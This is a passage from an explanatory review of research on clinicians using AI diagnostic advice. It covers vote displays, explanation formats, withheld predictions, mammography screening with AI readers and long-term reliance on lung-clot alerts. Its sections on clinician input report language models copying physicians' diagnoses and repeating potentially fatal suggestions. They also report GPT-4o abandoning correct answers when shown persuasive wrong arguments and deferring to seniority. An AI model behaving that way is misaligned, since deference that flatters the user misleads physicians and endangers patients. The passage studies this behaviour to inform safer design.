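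It is unclear how much the table contributed, because every group that saw the AI's opinion also had the table available. Everett and colleagues credit their design, since ordinary GPT-4 had not clearly helped physicians in an earlier trial with the same vignettes. But only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The 75% baseline came from the AI-second group's own first answers, so some of that group's improvement may have come from reconsidering the case. Physicians who could skip the table did at least as well as those who were supposed to see it every time.

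A hospital with three models could add a column to the table for each one. Ms. Kim's physician would then see which models agreed with her plan. But the trial compared one physician with one AI, so it doesn't show how physicians would use a table with three AI columns.

### Why the AI should answer before it sees the physician's view

In the AI-second group, GPT-4 received the physician's answers along with the case. It was told to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often failed to do so. Everett and colleagues compared 29 sessions from each group. When GPT-4 had received the physician's list, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it had answered without such a list, its answers included all three diagnoses from physicians' lists for the same cases only 3% of the time. Much of the agreement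 in the comparison table may therefore have been GPT-4 repeating the physician's own opinion.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect in 21 versions of eight models, using 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model diagnosed every case without notes, with notes based on the published experts' reasoning, and with misleading notes. The misleading notes left out the correct diagnosis, and they proposed next steps that an inexperienced doctor might choose. The instructions again told the models to analyse the case independently.

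On average, the expert notes made models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, and the misleading notes made them 5.4 points less likely to. Some of the gain must have come from copying, because the experts' lists contained the answer. The harm varied between models, from none to a loss of 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Models also repeated dangerous advice. Over 20 attempts at each case, GPT-4o repeated, at least once, 78% of the suggestions that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. The model that repeated the fewest, a version of Gemini 3 Pro, repeated 11%.

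The way a physician presents an opinion matters too. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 308 exam-style questions. After it answered, they told it that it was wrong and proposed another answer, with or without an argument.

| Message to GPT-4o | Right answers changed to the proposed wrong one | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
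| Proposed answer only | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Proposed answer with an argument | 31.2% | 93.5% |

GPT-4o itself had earlier fabricated the plausible arguments for wrong answers, on request. In a separate test without arguments, GPT-4o gave up a right answer 1.4% of the time when one physician disagreed and 22.0% of the time when three did. Rank also mattered. With the same patient details, Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model, switched to a medical student's answer in 3.5% of disagreements and to a specialist's in 14.4%.

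A model that rejects more of a clinician's wrong arguments isn't necessarily safer, because it can also reject more of the right ones. In a further test by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted almost every argument from a clinician, right or wrong. GPT-5 with extended reasoning accepted only 6% to 7% of strong arguments for a wrong diagnosis, but also only 26% to 28% of arguments for the right one.

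This creates another source of correlated errors when a physician consults several models. Suppose Ms. Kim's physician writes that she plans to give two litres of fluid, then asks all three models for their opinion. The model that would have objected might now agree, and she would see a unanimous vote instead of a split one. Choosing models from different developers would not prevent this, because her stated plan influences all of them.

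The obvious remedy is to have each model record its answer before it receives the physician's opinion. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that are easily swayed, but they base the recommendation on simulations and reasoning, not on a trial showing that physicians decide better. The AI-first group's results offer some indirect support, but that trial changed the order for the physicians as well as the AI.

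It is also harder than it sounds, because a patient's record usually contains the physician's working diagnosis. The models should be given her finding of crackles, but not her decision to give more fluid. A system would have to separate findings from opinions, which clinical notes often mix in one sentence. If the physician's view has to come first, it may help to say that she is unsure of it. Lopez and colleagues found that adding such a statement to the misleading notes recovered the lost accuracy in all three models they tested, without removing the benefit of expert notes.

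It is less clear whether the physician should also commit to an answer first. Committing first keeps her opinion independent, but the AI-first group made better final decisions. Everett and colleagues did not test having the physician and the AI both answer before either saw the other's opinion. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians' accuracy improved whether they used an AI agent during their own reasoning or only afterwards.

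### Arguments for and against a diagnosis

Another design gives no recommendation and leaves the physician to weigh the evidence. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this "evaluative AI" and gives the example of a suspicious skin lesion. The system removes unlikely conditions, then lists evidence for and against each remaining one, such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or actinic keratosis (a patch of sun-damaged skin). Weighing the evidence takes more effort than reading one recommendation, and some physicians may prefer a single answer.

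In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments rated a few kinds of argument. The study did not test whether the arguments improved their decisions. The physicians read ten reports of real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The cause could be an epileptic seizure, a faint, or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has a psychological cause.

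After giving their own diagnosis, the physicians rated three short arguments for the AI's diagnosis:

- The supporting argument named two features that pointed to the diagnosis.
- The counterfactual argument described which features would have pointed to a different diagnosis.
- The exclusion argument gave reasons for ruling out the other two diagnoses.

Participants found the supporting argument the easiest to understand and the most plausible, but most would not have used any of the three kinds of argument to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about the system's reliability or its confidence in each diagnosis. They also disliked seeing the same three kinds of argument for every patient, however simple or difficult the case.

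The physicians often ruled out other diagnoses when explaining their own reasoning, yet they gave low ratings to the AI's arguments for ruling out diagnoses. These arguments came from fixed templates with two features each, which may have been too little to rule out a diagnosis convincingly.

The study could hardly have detected an effect on accuracy, because the physicians did not revise their diagnoses after reading the arguments, and in eight of the ten cases every physician had already been right. All three arguments also supported the AI's answer, so none gave the physicians a reason to reject it. In Ms. Kim's case, this would be like presenting three arguments for more fluid and none for a vasopressor.

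The case for showing physicians both sides rests mainly on reasoning and on the debate experiments with lay people. The sepsis experiment is a reason for caution, because physicians who saw several plans did not clearly do better than those who got no advice. However, those plans came without arguments for and against them.

### Step-by-step reasons, or a list of alternatives

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared explanation formats. Each of 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 patients. The cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz, but the radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely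 diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (could be chance) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 80% | +12.2 points |

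The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons also did significantly better than either of the other AI groups. Some of this advantage came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to explain each step also changed its diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, and the advantage remained. But when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasons.

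Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when they saw the list of five diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it as their own in 63% of cases if its justification was correct and 80% if it wasn't. They followed a wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time when it was presented alone, and 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasons. These figures come from only four to seven cases per format, and GPT-4 did not always get the same cases wrong. Step-by-step reasons apparently helped radiologists reject a mistake no more than a bare answer did. The reasons may have helped mainly by giving radiologists better advice and making them more willing to accept it.

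Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of conditions that aren't on it. That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the 20 cases the right diagnosis was on the list but not first, and many radiologists evidently stayed with the first entry.

Zöller and colleagues' merged lists clearly beat the best single model only when a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top five counted, so physicians who mostly take the first entry would benefit little from them. A display might encourage these physicians to read further by naming a finding that distinguishes the first two diagnoses, but this idea still needs testing.

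### No answer when the system is unsure

A system can also withhold advice it identifies as likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. Developers often evaluate this with simulations, which assume that a clinician who gets no advice decides exactly as she would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, most of them physicians.

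The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them. The matching treatments were antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. Each clinician decided three cases without AI and then six with it. In three of those six, at least one of the AI's three predictions was potentially harmful. One group of clinicians saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones.

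The following results cover only the conditions that the AI got wrong, plus a few that it got right but whose predictions the researchers withheld to make the system more realistic.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

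Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but did not reduce the extra missed ones. A patient who needs antibiotics and doesn't get them may be harmed more than one who gets them unnecessarily. The researchers compared each AI arrangement with no AI but did not report a test comparing the two arrangements directly, so the rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% might be due to chance.

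Clinicians may have read "defers" as a hint that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other conditions. Among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points among the rest. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also differed in other ways, such as having a higher proportion of physicians.

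A real system would withhold advice much less accurately. In the experiment, the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction and very few right ones. A hospital might instead withhold advice whenever its models disagree, as *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* proposes for radiology. Physicians would still see wrong advice when all the models made the same mistake. The system would also withhold a lot of correct advice, because a two-to-one majority of independent models is still right as often as a single model.

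The cases that trigger the rule may also be those where a missed diagnosis is most likely. In the radiology study, the models often disagreed about subtle findings, such as an early lung opacity or a slightly enlarged heart. If radiologists responded to a missing answer as the clinicians in the experiment did, they might overlook more of these findings. A message such as "the models disagree about whether the heart is enlarged" could direct their attention to the disputed finding. No trial appears to have compared that wording with a plain refusal to answer.

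### Vote counts and side-by-side answers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether physicians make better decisions when shown the votes or separate answers of several AI models. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* came close. In that study, 13 clinicians diagnosed 100 images of the ear, then did so again three months later with advice that combined five models. They saw only the combined answer, without probabilities or any sign of whether the models had disagreed.

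Physicians can easily mistake a vote count for a probability. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four AI models judge whether medical answers were appropriate or overconfident, and compared their verdicts with those of two clinicians. When all four models approved an answer, the stricter clinician also approved it 74% of the time. When only two or three models approved, that clinician did so at most a third of the time, so a "3 of 4" vote meant much less than a 75% chance of the clinician's approval. The more lenient clinician approved 50% to 67% of the answers on which the models disagreed, so the right probability depends on whose standard the hospital adopts.

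The meaning of a split also varies with the finding. In *CheXthought* (2026), three AI models disagreed with each other on chest X-rays about as often as human readers did (33.8% and 31.8%), but the rates differed a lot for individual findings. For partial lung collapse, the models disagreed 52.9% of the time and the human readers 30.8%. For pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung, the figures were 20.9% and 37.6%. The models also agreed with each other much more than with human readers about whether an X-ray was normal, so a physician who saw "3 of 3: no finding" might be more reassured than she should be.

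Showing physicians each system's answer side by side preserves information that a vote count removes. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested five AI systems on 150 primary care cases. All five gave the right leading diagnosis in 70 cases, and all five were wrong in eight. In another nine cases, only one system was right. A majority vote could not have selected the right diagnosis in those nine cases. A physician who saw all five answers would have seen the right one, but would still have had to recognize it among four wrong answers.

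A display of several models' diagnoses becomes harder to read as the models disagree more. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (2025) describes a system that reports the level of agreement among many models and keeps the minority diagnoses. Cases with more than 80% agreement produced four different diagnoses on average, while those with less than 60% produced 32. Few physicians would have time to consider 32 diagnoses, so a designer has to leave some out and could omit the one that matters.

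Some direct evidence also suggests that showing disagreement may not improve people's judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested displays that split an AI system's advice by type of data and showed whether the parts agreed. The displays changed how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. Showing physicians a vote count could easily have the same effect.

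### Ms. Kim's split vote on each screen

The table shows what Ms. Kim's physician would learn from each design. The wording on the screens is invented.

| Design | What the physician reads | What she can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | "More than 1 litre of fluid, no vasopressor." | That one model disagreed |
| Vote count | "More than 1 litre of fluid: 2 of 3 models." | What the third model recommends, and why |
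| Side-by-side answers | "Fluid. Fluid. Vasopressor." | That the disagreement is about the crackles |
| Step-by-step reasons for the majority answer | "Her blood pressure is 71/53 and she has had only 1 litre, so she needs more." | The third model's objection, unless the reasons happen to mention it |
| Arguments for and against | A case for fluid and a case for a vasopressor | That two models chose fluid and only one chose a vasopressor |
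| Comparison with her own plan | "You: half a litre, then reassess. Two models: more fluid than that. One model: a vasopressor instead." | Whether her plan influenced the models, if they read it first |
| No answer | "The models disagree. Please decide without AI advice." | Both plans and the reasons for them |

A warning light like the one in the physician trial would reveal even less about the disagreement, because it would show only the models' average confidence in the fluid plan.

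The crackles are probably the most useful finding to show the physician, because she can check them in less than a minute. The screen might reasonably recommend more than a litre of fluid and add, "One of three models recommends a vasopressor instead, because crackles may mean that fluid is collecting in the patient's lungs." Each model would answer before seeing the physician's plan or the other models' answers, so that the objection could not be lost in discussion, as correct minority views sometimes were in the audited panels.

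This design is based on reasoning rather than a trial. It makes a single concrete proposal, the format physicians seemed to handle best in the sepsis experiment, and replaces the vote with a reason they can check. Physicians might still trust the recommendation less whether or not it is right, as lay people did when they saw an unexplained second opinion.

The physician would also see objections often, and most of them would be wrong. If three independent models are each right 90% of the time, they disagree in 27% of cases, and the majority is right in 90% of those. The system could show only objections that depend on something she can check at the bedside. That would spare her many false alarms, but it would also hide a correct objection based on a drug trial she has no time to look up.

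## AI and radiologists as separate readers in clinical use

Breast screening programmes already have a procedure for handling conflicting opinions about the same image, and some have tried adding an AI system to it. This is the closest thing in routine care to a test of how clinicians treat an AI adviser that disagrees with other advisers.

### Two readings and a discussion

In Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's assessments. If both find nothing suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. If either sees a possible sign of cancer, two radiologists, not necessarily the same two, discuss the images and decide whether to recall her for further imaging. If the suspicion remains after that imaging, she has a biopsy.

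Unlike a majority vote, double reading needs only one flag to start a discussion. The first stage is meant to miss as little as possible, and the discussion then removes most of the false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* found that, across 99,013 screens, the second radiologist led to 612 extra recalls and the detection of 82 more cancers, so about one in seven of the extra recalls found a cancer.

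### AI as a third reader

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women separately. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a discussion where the radiologists could see the AI's score and the areas it had marked. Lunit, which makes the AI system, covered some of the hospital's costs.

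This arrangement keeps the first readings independent, so a wrong AI rating can't shift a radiologist's first rating towards it, as wrong AI ratings seem to have done in the mammography experiment described earlier.

Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

| First readers | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
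|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI found 11 more cancers and led to slightly fewer recalls. Adding AI to both radiologists found 19 more cancers than the radiologists did alone, but also led to 87 more recalls and almost 1,900 more discussions. The row for AI alone is less realistic than it looks, because radiologists still decided whom to recall and knew how their colleagues had read the images.

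### How the discussion treated a dissenting AI

A second analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, covers 54,991 women and groups the cases by which reader flagged them.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Cases discussed | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
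| Both radiologists, but not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| One radiologist and AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

In each of the first two rows, one reader disagreed with the other two. When that reader was a radiologist, the discussion led to a recall about three times as often as when it was the AI. The radiologists also seem to have given little weight to the AI finding nothing. When both radiologists had flagged a mammogram and the AI had not, they recalled more than half of the women, but only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer.

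One explanation is that people trust a colleague more than a machine. In their first paper, Dembrower and colleagues suggest that radiologists in the discussion leaned towards a normal result when they knew two colleagues had already seen nothing wrong. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes a second explanation from the later paper, that the AI may flag signs that are harder for a radiologist to see. A radiologist who looks at the marked area and finds nothing has some reason to dismiss the flag, whether the AI or a colleague raised it.

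The high cancer rate among the AI-only recalls does not prove that the radiologists should have recalled more of the women flagged only by the AI. They recalled fewer than one in twenty, presumably those with the most suspicious images, and there might have been very few cancers among the other 1,800. Those women had no biopsy, so only later follow-up can show how many cancers were missed.

### Was it right to overrule the AI?

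Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had that follow-up for 45,602 women from two London screening centres, and knew which of them had developed cancer in the 39 months after screening. They took the women's past mammograms and replaced the second reader's original decision with that of a Google AI system. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then settled the cases that needed discussion, a step British programmes call arbitration.

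The AI had flagged many cancers early, but most of this advantage disappeared in arbitration. Among women whose cancers caused symptoms before their next screening appointment, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the original mammograms, compared with 15.4% when both readers were human. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%.

The pairs overruled the AI on 2,400 women. They were right about 2,307 of them (96%), but the other 93 had cancer or later developed it. The original screening had also missed 80 of these cancers.

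Many of the wrong decisions were understandable. The researchers knew the exact location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked only the wrong place. In another 20 it had marked both the cancer and harmless areas. Earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, also influenced the readers, who could dismiss a marked shadow because it had not changed for years. For 24 women, though, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the pair still dismissed it. The readers saw the marks without a score or a reason, and Warren and colleagues suggest adding a confidence value and the type of abnormality.

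A German study suggests that recalling more of the women flagged by AI may not find many more cancers. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added a different AI system to double reading for 15,356 women. Subtracting their results for two readers from those for three gives 861 cases flagged only by AI, of which 149 led to a recall and 10 to a cancer diagnosis. The German radiologists recalled 17% of these women, almost four times the share in Stockholm, but found a similar number of cancers per flag (1.2%, compared with 1.0% in Stockholm). This comparison is rough because the two programmes used different software and served different populations.

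The German results also show why separate readers are useful. AI alone found ten cancers, of which nine were invasive, all of a type that tends to grow slowly. It missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Finding more slow-growing cancers may save lives, but it may also lead to treatment for some that would never have caused harm.

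Disagreement also takes up staff time. In London, replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of human readings before arbitration, but arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at one centre and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. The first centre had previously discussed only cases where its readers disagreed, while the second had discussed every proposed recall. Even so, Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% and 44%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

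### Five years of AI flags for lung clots

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed radiologists for longer than the year or so that screening trials cover. They studied a US hospital system that introduced AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The AI went live at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022, and the data include almost 63,000 scans from the period with AI. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. Otherwise the radiologist sees a grey indicator.

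Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the gap is weak evidence about trust because only about 10% of these scans show a clot. Even a radiologist who never looked at the AI's result would agree with most of the negative ones.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate stayed roughly level. They may have learned that these results were usually right, or they may have started checking them less carefully. The hospital may also have encouraged agreement, since a radiologist who wrongly dismisses a positive result could face legal trouble.

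The rejection rate can't distinguish learning from over-reliance. Suppose, for example, that 85 of every 100 flags are correct, and that in the first year radiologists reject 12 of the 15 false flags and 18 of the 85 correct ones.

| | False flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 12 of 15 | 18 of 85 | 79 |
| Second year, after learning | 12 of 15 | 0 of 85 | 97 |
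| Second year, with less checking | 5 of 15 | 7 of 85 | 83 |

The rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% in both versions of the second year. When radiologists check less, they accept ten false flags instead of three, and each could lead to unnecessary blood-thinning treatment. They still make more correct decisions than in the first year because most flags are correct. Over-reliance can therefore grow while accuracy rises, and a hospital that tracked only accuracy would miss it.

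To distinguish learning from over-reliance, researchers need to know which flags were correct. They could ask experts to reread a random sample of flagged scans from each year, without seeing the AI's result or the original report. Radiologists who had learned would reject correct flags less often and false flags as often as before, while those who had become over-reliant would accept more false flags. A hospital could also hide the AI's result on a random sample of scans until the radiologist had recorded a first opinion, which would show whether radiologists' own reading had become less accurate.

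The available data are only suggestive. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of one on which the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag. In 31% of these cases, the radiologist and the AI then agreed that there was a clot. Some of the rejected flags may therefore have been correct, but the percentages imply only about 26 such patients, and a new clot could have formed between the scans. Death rates and the share of scans diagnosed with a clot barely changed after radiologists started using the AI. Neither result rules out over-reliance, because extra false diagnoses could have offset clots that radiologists missed.

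The software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the picture in an alert, which suggests how often they looked at the AI's evidence, but this doesn't settle the question either. Those who did this least and those who did it most both agreed with about 81% of positive results, while a group in between agreed with 91%. The first group may have ignored the AI, and the second may have examined its evidence and found faults. Averages also hide large differences between radiologists, some of whom still rejected about half of the flags after five years.

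### Language models that check another AI

Several models can also help monitor whether an AI product is working after the decision has been made. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial product that checks CT scans for bleeding in the brain. Checking its results by hand would take too much expert time, so they had nine language models read the conclusions of radiologists' reports on 29,766 scans from 14 hospitals. Each model recorded whether the report described bleeding, and they compared the models' pooled vote with the product's result.

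The researchers measured agreement between the product and the reports on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.52 when GPT-4o read the reports alone and between 0.56 and 0.57 when groups of models voted. Flanders and colleagues consider the groups more reliable, but the product also makes mistakes, so closer agreement with it doesn't prove that the groups read the reports more accurately.

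The vote also could not correct mistakes that the models shared. All nine received the same instructions, and they often counted bleeding or swelling on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull. Experts reviewed 1,726 reports, mostly ones where the models and the product disagreed, and even they could not tell from 14% of the reports whether the patient had a new bleed. Today's models would probably read the clear reports better, but they can't recover information that a report leaves out.

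A more serious limitation is that the radiologists had seen the product's results before writing their reports. If a radiologist accepts a false alarm, the report will describe bleeding, and the monitoring system will count the false alarm as correct. The method can therefore detect disagreement between radiologists and the product, but not over-reliance. A second image-reading product would provide a more independent check, though Flanders and colleagues consider running several such products too expensive.

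### Two products on the same scan

No published report appears to describe a hospital that routinely runs two competing AI products on the same images and records what happens when they disagree. Researchers have compared such products on stored scans. For example, *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested three products that detect bleeding in the brain, but the hospital in the study used none of them routinely.

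*Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* (Jöbstl, Luger and colleagues, 2026) gives the best idea of how often products might conflict. The researchers ran three commercial products on chest scans from 740 patients in Innsbruck to find nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. The products found similar numbers of nodules that needed attention (375, 341 and 373), but not always the same ones. About a quarter of the total, 102 nodules, were missed by at least one product.

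A hospital with all three products would need a rule for these conflicts. Showing radiologists only the nodules that every product found would hide those 102. Showing them everything that any product found would leave them at least 730 false findings to dismiss, such as blood vessels, because one product alone produced that many.

Products can also agree that a nodule is present but measure its size differently, and even a small difference can change the patient's care when a guideline uses narrow size categories. Under British guidelines, one product's measurements would have led to a one-year follow-up scan for 44 nodules and another's for 18. Under a second set of guidelines, with broader size categories, the choice of product made no significant difference. A physician could settle some of these conflicts by measuring the nodule herself, but she would need to be told that the products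 disagreed.

Even one AI product can produce more disagreements with radiologists than a department could discuss. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a product's output differed from the radiologist's report on 546 of 650 scans. A specialist reviewed the differences and sided with the radiologist's report in all but two.

### Routine care and written cases

Clinical data can show how reliance changes over years, as in the lung clot study, and how radiologists respond to a conflicting AI result while a real patient is waiting. Clinical data also include disease at its normal frequency. In Stockholm, screening found cancer in about one woman in 200, so most flags were false alarms and radiologists had good reason to expect any given flag to be false. An experiment in which a third or half of the images show cancer can't reproduce that expectation.

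An advantage of written cases is that researchers know the right answer to each one, including those nobody flagged. Researchers can also plant errors in them, which would be unethical in a real patient's record.

Warren and colleagues combined some of these strengths by having readers decide real cases with known outcomes. But the readers knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, and they had little time to get used to the AI.

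HealthDay's *AI Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a trial in routine care that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The AI selected which mammograms two radiologists would read and also showed radiologists its findings as they read. The trial is strong evidence that this combined use of AI was safe, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists would have done better or worse if they had read the images before seeing the AI's findings.
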